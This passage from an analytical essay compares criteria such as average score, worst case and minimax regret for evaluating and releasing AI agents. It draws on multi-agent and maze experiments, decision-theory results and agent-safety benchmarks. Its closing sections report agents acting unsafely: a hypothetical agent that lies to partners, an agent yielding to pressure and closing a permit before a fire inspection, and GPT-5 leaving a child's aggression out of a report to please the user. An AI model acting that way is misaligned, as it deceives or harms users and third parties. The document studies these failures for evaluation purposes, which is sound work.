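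In this game, another agent could match the maximin-trained agent's worst-case score and reply better to cooperation from some partners, but it couldn't reduce the largest regret. Villin and colleagues suggest that both the average and the largest regret could improve. Constant defection earns 7 with the tit-for-tat partner who opens by cooperating, for example, while an agent that defected, then cooperated, then defected again would earn 10. But to earn 3 with the constant defector, an agent must open by defecting and continue for as long as its partner does. Two copies of any such agent will defect throughout, so any agent that guarantees 3 points has a largest regret of at least 9.

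The maximin-trained agent also has the highest average with the new pool, but the make-up of the pools explains this more simply than a benefit from preparing for the worst would. Each agent's copy is one of 10 partners in the first pool and one of 513 in the second. The maximin-trained agent averages about 8.2 with the other nine training partners. The average-trained agent roughly follows the rule of cooperating until its partner defects. If it earns 12 with its copy, as two agents following that rule exactly would, it also averages about 8.2 with the other nine. The two agents may therefore already have been level with training partners other than their copies.

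The maximin-trained agent has the same lowest score and largest regret in both pools because both figures come from its match against a copy of itself, which new partners can't affect. The table has no error bars, and Villin and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for this game.

### Two kitchens

The second experiment uses Melting Pot's cooking game, where two cooks prepare tomato soup and each earn 20 points per delivery. Each cook sees only the part of the kitchen around it. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners for practice and another ten for testing, using the same procedure with different random seeds. Within each group, the partners differed in their attitude to risk and in the weight they put on the other cook's reward. A third set came from Melting Pot.

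Each agent trained for 40 million steps, with three seeds per method. The scores below combine two kitchens, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Partners | Agent | Average | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Maximin-trained | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 266.0 ± 7.9 |
| | Regret-trained | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 230.7 ± 28.2 |
| | Average-trained | 209.7 ± 23.9 | 96.8 ± 13.4 | 357.6 ± 16.1 |
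| New | Maximin-trained | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
| | Regret-trained | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
| | Average-trained | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Melting Pot | Maximin-trained | 273.8 ± 4.9 | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 118.0 ± 7.1 |
| | Regret-trained | 206.8 ± 12.6 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 187.1 ± 13.0 |
| | Average-trained | 171.8 ± 21.1 | 106.3 ± 9.3 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |

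The maximin-trained agent has the highest average with all three sets of partners, including the training partners. The criteria themselves can't explain its lead with the training partners, because an agent that fully maximized its average with them would score at least as high. The average-trained agent must therefore have finished at least 57 points below the best possible average with those partners.

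Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights act as a *curriculum*, giving the agent more practice where it is currently doing badly. Their learning curves fit this idea. In one kitchen, the agent trained with equal weights made almost no progress with at least one partner, and its lowest score stayed near 0. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The paper doesn't train the equal-weights agent for longer to see whether it catches up, or test shifting the weights by a rule unrelated to the worst case.

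In the cooking runs, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method picks a partner at random 5% of the time, whatever the weights, to keep its score estimates up to date. This helps the maximin-trained agent because it keeps training with the easier partners, which it nearly stopped doing in the smaller game.

Villin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that poor estimates of the best achievable scores may have worsened the regret-trained agent's performance. Each estimate came from a separate agent that trained for 10 million steps, a quarter as many as the main agent. If the estimate for a difficult partner is too low, the main agent gets too little practice with that partner.

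Three seeds are too few to settle the smaller differences. The regret-trained agent has the lowest regret with both the training partners and the new ones, but its lead over the maximin-trained agent is at most about one standard error of the difference. With the training partners, the maximin-trained agent leads the average-trained agent in average score by 2.4 standard errors, but a conventional significance test would require about four with so few runs. The maximin-trained agent's lead in worst-case score with the same partners is clearer, at about seven standard errors. Since every run used the same ten training partners and ten new partners, the standard errors don't show how much the results would change with another pool.

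An agent may gain little from practising with a pool under equal weights. The fictitious play baseline had never practised with the pool, yet it averaged 152.2 with the new partners, about the same as the average-trained agent's 151.4. The maximin-trained agent's worst-case score fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the new ones, even though the same procedure produced both groups of partners.

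### Cheese, dishes and keys

A larger comparison of average and regret training comes from research on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal and the intended one called for the same behaviour in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

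Training an agent for its average score gives little protection against failure when the mix of situations changes. Suppose a mouse is scored from 0 to 1 on finding cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after release, the mouse may fail most of the time. Its largest regret is already high in training, because that measure ignores how often each maze appears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.01 of the smallest possible largest regret is also within 0.01 of the best average under any mix of the mazes, as long as it can see which maze it is in.

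They tested this in three maze worlds:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so it may learn to collect more than it needs.

The share of revealing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The agents were then tested on newly generated revealing mazes. Average training sampled mazes at their given frequencies. Regret training used an adversary that stored mazes with high estimated regret and replayed them. A stronger version, ACCEL, also made small edits to the stored mazes.

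Training for the average score worked in the first and third worlds when about 10% of the mazes were revealing, and in the second when about 1% were. In the first world, every regret method succeeded with 1%. When ACCEL was given the best achievable score in each maze, it did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

Longer training didn't remove the difference. In the second world, the average-trained agent gradually learned the right goal when 0.1% of the mazes were revealing. When the share was lower, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods did after 200 million.

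When ACCEL lacked the exact best scores, however, it did worse than training for the average score in the world with keys and chests. It estimated regret as the agent's highest score so far in a maze minus its current score. In the revealing mazes of this world, chests are scarce and an agent rarely reaches a high score by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary chose those mazes too rarely.

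Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that two common estimates of regret have a similar bias, favouring levels the agent already solves often. One measures how much better the agent does than expected, and the other relies on its best score so far, so both tend to be low for the hardest levels. Their alternative looks for points where an attempt goes worse than the agent's own value estimates predicted. Impossible levels can also produce such points, so they score any level the agent has never solved as zero. They report better results than with the earlier estimates, but the zero rule could also exclude solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

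Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin training in the first and third worlds. It failed even in ordinary mazes, although it had succeeded in the kitchens. In the first world, the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the adversary's stored mazes for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. Mazes with unreachable cheese have the same effect on training as degenerate partners. The cooking pool had no obvious equivalent, because Villin and colleagues had chosen cooperative partners for it.

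### From mazes to partners

A partner who exposes a bad habit plays the same role as a revealing maze. For example, a bargaining agent might learn to believe whatever it is told because nearly every partner in training is honest. Training for the average score could then stop before the agent learns to check what it is told, while training for regret would give it more practice with partners who lie.

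This requires a training pool that contains liars, or a way to create them. The adversaries that only replayed mazes couldn't find revealing mazes when the training mixture had none. ACCEL could, but only in a variant whose edits could move the cheese out of the corner. The scores with liars must also be right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reflects the designers' intentions even in rare mazes, and the equivalent may be hard to ensure for unusual partners.

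The biggest difference is that an agent can see the maze but often can't tell at the start what kind of partner it has met. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by the *irreducible regret gap*, which is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret on the mix of partners the agent will actually meet. In the corridor example, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is ½, which an agent gets by tossing a coin. If every partner after release goes left, an agent that always went left would have no regret, so the gap is ½ and the coin-tossing agent earns only half of what was possible. Beukman and colleagues' stepwise version of minimax regret could help with partners the agent can recognise.

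*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies a game in which a Blue team searches for a flag whose location only the opposing Red team knows. If Blue plans for the flag to be on the right 60% of the time, Red can exploit this. Minimax regret would prepare Blue equally for every location, however unlikely. The paper's compromise lets the probabilities change, but only in ways that keep rare locations rare. Suppose Blue's estimates for five locations are 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and the threshold for a rare location is 12%. The last two cannot exceed 12%, while any of the first three could rise to 100%. Blue then minimises its largest average regret over all the probability distributions this allows.

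Strategies trained this way had substantially better worst-case results than ones that maximised the average. But Aggarwal and How point out that a better regret guarantee doesn't imply a higher score, or a higher worst-case score than maximin gives.

### Choosing an objective and choosing a criterion

These experiments are better evidence about how to train agents than about how to judge them. In the kitchens with Melting Pot's partners, the maximin-trained agent had the best average score, the best worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret. A tester who cares only about the average should also choose it, so the result gives no reason to prefer the worst-case criterion.

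The maze study also judges its agents by an average, taken over revealing mazes instead of the training mixture. The two criteria don't conflict in principle in these mazes, because the mouse can see the whole maze and a single policy can do as well as possible in every one. That policy has both the highest average and zero regret. Regret training did better because it gave imperfect agents more useful practice. Agents A, B and C, by contrast, each give up points with some partners to gain them with others, and better training methods wouldn't help a tester choose among them.

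The Prisoner's Dilemma comes closest to a real conflict between criteria. With the training pool, the regret-trained agent scores 0.31 points lower on average than the average-trained agent, but its largest regret is 1.18 lower. The maximin-trained agent scores 0.85 points lower on average and its largest regret is 4.03 higher, but its lowest score is 1 point higher. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the points represent, which the experiment can't determine.

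The worst-case score can still be used to judge finished agents, even though maximin training failed in the mazes. A tester can remove the unsolvable mazes and take each agent's lowest score over the rest, however the agents were trained. The best way to train for one criterion may even be to optimize a different one. In ROTATE's results, regret training usually gave a better worst score than hostile training. A developer who has chosen a criterion can therefore train agents in several ways and use it to compare them, with partners that none of the agents has trained with.

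## From a score to a release decision

A tester who has scored an agent still has to decide whether to release it. Under any criterion, the tester may approve an agent that turns out to do harm (a *false approval*) or hold back one that would have done well (a *false refusal*).

| Criterion | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The pool lacks the partner who would defeat the agent, so its lowest score is too high. | One partner whom the agent will almost never meet pulls the score below the floor. |
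| Average | Good results with common partners outweigh a disaster with rare ones. | The pool has a larger share of difficult partners than the market does. |
| Percentile | Failures beyond the cut-off don't affect the score, however bad they are. | If the tester slightly overestimates how common a bad partner is, the score can drop to the result with that partner. |
| Tail mean | In a wide tail, ordinary results dilute the worst failures. | Partners with whom nobody can do well fill the tail. |
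| Minimax regret | All candidates fail with the same partner, so none of them shows regret. | A specialist excels with one partner, which raises the other agents' regret. |

The right balance between false approvals and false refusals depends on how much harm each does. If the harm from releasing a bad agent would be 50 times the benefit from releasing a good one, the tester should approve an agent only if the chance that it is bad is below 1/51, or about 2%. False refusals are harder to notice, because people complain about a bad agent that was released, but nobody sees what a rejected agent would have done. A tester who adjusts the floor after each visible mistake will therefore tend to set it too high.

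### No rule meets every condition

The table might suggest that someone should look for a better rule. Milnor compared the existing ones by listing conditions that a sensible rule should meet. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, discusses five conditions that appear in Milnor's work in the same or a similar form. They concern a decision-maker who has no idea how likely each state is. For agents and partners, they are:

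- *Transitivity.* If one agent ranks at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, the first ranks at least as high as the third.
- *Symmetry.* When only two agents are candidates, they tie if swapping two partners turns one agent's row of scores into the other's.
- *Dominance.* An agent ranks above another if it does at least as well with every partner and better with at least one.
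- *Independence of the candidate list.* Adding a candidate doesn't change how two others compare.
- *Duplication.* Replacing a partner with two identical copies doesn't change the ranking.

Gustafsson proves that no rule can meet all five:

1. Agent G scores 80 with one partner and 40 with another, and Agent H scores 40 and 80. By symmetry, they tie.
2. The tester replaces the second partner with two copies. G now has 80, 40 and 40, and H has 40, 80 and 80. By duplication, they still tie.
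3. Agent J joins with 80, 80 and 40. Swapping the first and third partners turns H's scores into J's, so H and J would tie if they were the only candidates. By independence, they also tie when G is present, and G and H still tie when J is.
4. By transitivity, G and J tie. But J beats G with the second partner and equals it with the others, so dominance requires J to rank higher.

A sixth condition is that adding the same number to every agent's score with one partner shouldn't change the ranking. Minimax regret and the average meet this condition, but the worst case does not. Suppose a platform gives 40 points in compensation to any user whose agent meets an exploiter. In the running table, the scores with the exploiter rise to 40 for A, 80 for B and 65 for C. The lowest scores are now 40 for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, so the worst-case choice moves from B to C, even though B still scores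 15 more than C with the exploiter and no other difference between agents has changed.

This apparent flaw in the worst-case rule has a reasonable defence. Once the platform pays compensation, an exploiter can no longer leave anyone badly off, so protection against exploiters matters less. The worst-case rule suits a tester who cares how badly a user can end up, while the sixth condition suits one who cares only about what the choice of agent changes.

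All five rules in the next table satisfy transitivity and symmetry. The table shows which of the other conditions each rule can break when the average, the percentile and the tail mean use equal weights.

| Rule | Dominance | Candidate list | Duplication | Added constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | breaks | meets | meets | breaks |
| Average | meets | meets | breaks | meets |
| Percentile | breaks | meets | breaks | breaks |
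| Tail mean | breaks | meets | breaks | breaks |
| Minimax regret | breaks | breaks | meets | meets |

Some of these failures are easy to repair, but the repair causes another failure. The worst-case rule breaks dominance because it uses only the lowest score, so raising A's 90 to 100 wouldn't help A. The tester could break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. That restores dominance, but copies of a partner can then change the ranking. Measuring regret against the best possible policy removes the dependence on the candidate list but breaks symmetry, because a score of 50 is then perfect with a partner who allows at most 50 and poor with one who allows 100.

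An older theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggests which condition to give up. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. Suppose a rule meets transitivity, symmetry, independence of the candidate list and duplication, and never ranks an agent below one that it equals or beats with every partner. Such a rule can depend only on each agent's best and worst scores. An agent that scores 80, 80, 80 and 0 with four partners must therefore tie with one that scores 80, 0, 0 and 0.

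Few testers would accept that tie. To avoid it while keeping the other conditions, they have to give up duplication or symmetry, which means deciding how much each partner counts. Gustafsson gives up duplication, and argues that every plausible rule, not just equal weighting, has the problem of being sensitive to how one divides up the possibilities. A tester with records of past partners can give up symmetry instead and lose little, since there is no reason to treat exploiters and cooperative partners alike if one kind is known to be rarer. That tester can still satisfy duplication by dividing a partner's weight between its copies.

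### Whose losses count

All these conditions take the scores as given, and so far each score has been the tested agent's own return. An agent can raise that return by harming its partner. Suppose Agent K bargains like C but lies to cooperative partners. Lying raises its return with them from 75 to 95 and cuts theirs from 70 to 5.

| | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55 | 0 | 40 |
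| Agent B | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Agent C | 52.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Agent K | 57.5 | 25 | 15 |

K, the liar, now ranks first on both average and regret. The tester could add the partner's result to the score with some weight. But K gains 20 points by taking 65 from its partner, so it would still rank above C on average if a partner's point counted for less than 31% of a user's point. The tester can avoid this trade-off by setting a separate limit on harm. For example, rejecting any agent that deceives its partner in more than 1% of episodes would rule out K, however high its score.

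Harm is better defined by what the agent does, such as lying, breaking an agreement or hurting someone outside the deal, than by a partner's low score alone. A hard bargain may leave the partner with little and still be fair. Partners that exploit Agent A score well, so a tester who counted their gains as a benefit would be rewarding A for its weakness.

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, treat harm as a separate term. They simulate populations that mix honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial agents. Each interaction has a probability *p* of being beneficial. In the baseline settings, a beneficial interaction is worth 2 points to the two parties together, while a harmful one costs them 1 and does another 2 points of harm that they need not bear. If the parties share equally, and leaving out fees and reputation,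 each one's expected payoff is

½ × [2*p* − (1 − *p*)] − ρ × 2(1 − *p*),

where ρ is the share of the outside harm charged to that party. When ρ is 0, the interaction pays for an agent if *p* is above 33%. When ρ is 1, it pays only if *p* is above 71%. Between those figures, the agent profits only because others bear the harm.

But deducting the full harm from each party's payoff counts it twice. The interaction is worthwhile for everyone taken together when *p* is above 60%, and deducting half the harm from each party's payoff gives each of them that same threshold. A tester who deducts harm from scores should likewise deduct it only once.

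When Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents heavily for outside harm, total welfare fell from 262 to −67, but the interactions that went ahead were as harmful as before because the agents didn't adapt. An agent with a frozen policy can't adapt to a tester's deductions either, so deducting harm from its score helps only if it leads the tester to release a different agent or none.

The result also depends on how the tester detects harm. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 356 office tasks with real tools, such as a browser and a file system. A script checked for actual damage at the end of each task, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A judge model read the agent's reasoning and actions, and also counted failed unsafe attempts. The model o3-mini had the highest unsafe rate of the seven according to the judge (73%) and the lowest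 according to the scripts (32%). A tester who relied on the scripts could approve an agent that often attempted unsafe actions without succeeding. But the scripts also caught damage that the judge missed, especially in tasks involving passwords and other credentials, so neither check was enough alone.

### A floor, then a ranking

Limits on harm work like the floors on scores discussed earlier. The tester first removes every agent that fails a minimum requirement, then ranks the rest. In the original running table, a floor of 20 points with every partner removes Agent A. Of the two agents left, C has the higher average. It also has the lower maximum regret, 15 against B's 35, when only B and C count as candidates. The tester would have ranked A and C differently under the average and regret, but with A removed, there is no need to choose between the two measures.

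Evaluators should apply the floor before calculating regret. Adding Agent D, the specialist that scored 100 with the erratic partner and 0 with the others, moved the minimax-regret choice from C to A. Applying the floor first removes both D and A. A developer could still enter a specialist that passes the floor.

Measurement error matters most for scores near the floor. C's score of 25 with the exploiter is only 5 points above it. Suppose scores in single episodes with the exploiter have a standard deviation of 30. After 50 episodes, the tester could be 95% confident only that C's true mean is above 18, which is below the floor of 20. After 100 episodes with the same average, the lower bound rises to just over 20, and C passes.

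If the tester applies this test to every partner and approves only agents that pass with all of them, the chance of approving an agent whose true mean with some partner is below the floor is at most 5%, however many partners there are. But false refusals become more likely as the pool grows. If results are independent, an agent with a 95% chance of passing with each of 100 partners has a 0.6% chance of passing with all of them. A larger pool therefore needs more episodes per partner, or the tester will refuse nearly every agent.

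### When nobody passes

If the tester adds the stonewaller, the partner with whom every agent scores 0, no agent meets the floor of 20. The tester then has three options.

The tester can refuse to release any agent. Whether this is right depends on what the 0 means and what users would do without an agent. With a stonewaller, a 0 means no deal, and users who bargained for themselves would get no deal either. Refusing release would protect nobody and would deprive users of the gains from all the other partners. With the impostor from the discussion of regret, the agents gave away bank details that users would have kept to themselves, so refusal makes sense unless the tester can keep impostors out.

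This suggests setting the floor relative to what users would achieve alone. With that floor, the impostor causes a failure but the stonewaller does not. This standard can also be demanding. If users acting alone would score 50 with an exploiter, Agent C's score of 25 passes only if the tester tolerates a 25-point shortfall.

The second option is to release the agent but restrict who may connect to it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 would-be partners are impostors, and an identity check stops 45 of them but also turns away 95 of the 950 honest partners. If C would have averaged 52.5 points with those 95, the firm gives up about 5,000 points to prevent 45 failures. The check is worthwhile only if each failure does more than about 110 points of harm, which is plausible if an impostor empties a bank account but not if it stonewalls and wastes some time. The tester also has to test the check with partners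 who try to get past it.

Restrictions can easily do more harm than good. Aiersilan and Savitt report that strict rules combining a transaction tax, random audits and quick suspensions cut welfare by more than 40% without improving safety. Their scenarios also differ in the mix of agents and in the payoffs, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the rules. They found that suspensions needed careful tuning, because a low threshold for suspending agents destroyed much of the system's value.

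The third option is to exclude the partner from the decision and explain why. The tester could argue that no policy can score more than 0 with the stonewaller, because it rejects every offer, and that a failed deal does no damage. Both claims can be checked. "All our candidates failed" isn't a sufficient reason, because a better agent might succeed. The tester should write down the grounds for exclusion before seeing the scores and publish the results with and without the partner. Otherwise a developer could discard whichever partner blocked release.

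### What agent-safety benchmarks report

Few published safety benchmarks vary the partner, so few would let a tester apply these rules to partners. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compare their benchmark with 24 earlier evaluations, 18 of which lack multi-turn conversations with a user. Their own tasks vary both the user, who may be well-meaning or malicious, and simulated colleagues or customers, who may try to manipulate the agent or have goals that conflict with the user's. The researchers analyse the effect of the user's intentions and find that many unsafe actions came from harmless-looking requests with an easy but unsafe solution.

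The headline results are still mean rates. According to the judge model, agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which they got far enough to face the danger. Counting only those tasks affects the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 63% and GPT-5's was 53%, but DeepSeek-R1 failed early in 49% of tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-5. Over all tasks, the unsafe rates were therefore about 32% and 34%. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate is slightly lower only because it more often failed before it could do anything dangerous. A tester who used the overall rate could approve DeepSeek-R1 and then find that it became more dangerous once somebody fixed its trouble with websites.

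Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a hostile partner throughout *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, each with two versions of the agent's instructions. In every episode, a language model played a user who pressured the agent and adapted to its replies, usually for up to four turns. In one scenario, the agent handled building permits, and the user kept pressing it to close a case before a deadline. The agent gave in although the fire-safety inspection was still pending, and the risk fell on the building's future occupants.

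On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes, and several exceeded 70%. These figures average over all the scenarios, so they aren't worst-case scores. They also don't estimate how often an agent would go wrong with ordinary users, because the test included none. The paper reports separate results for 16 types of risk, several with rates above 60%. These results are more useful to a tester who wants to set a floor for each type.

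*SafePro* (Zhou, Jangam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 275 professional tasks, each containing a harmful request, and reports both an overall rate and separate rates for nine sectors of the economy. In one task, GPT-5 wrote a report on a schoolchild and left out his aggressive behaviour because the user wanted earlier work with him to look successful. The sectors show how the choice of summary can matter, although they aren't partners.

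| Unsafe rate | All tasks | Worst sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.3% | 38.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash is safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but its worst-sector result, in finance, is worse. There were only 22 finance tasks, so two more safe responses would have reversed the worst-sector comparison. The other six models rank in the same order by either measure, apart from a tie between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

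All three benchmarks base their headline rates on single attempts at a task. A user who can repeat a request may succeed much more often. In tests by Angell and colleagues, a model rarely gave a harmful answer on a single attempt, but over thousands of attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to most requests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest unsafe rate in every SafePro sector, tying with GPT-5.2 in one. It therefore ranks first by average, worst sector and largest regret, so a tester choosing among the eight models wouldn't need to decide between these rules. It still behaved unsafely in more than a fifth of the tasks, so whether to release it depends on the floor. SafePro's unsafe rate doesn't measure false refusals, because every task contains a harmful request and an agent that refused them all would get a perfect score. The tester also has to give the agent harmless work to find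 out what users would lose if it weren't released.
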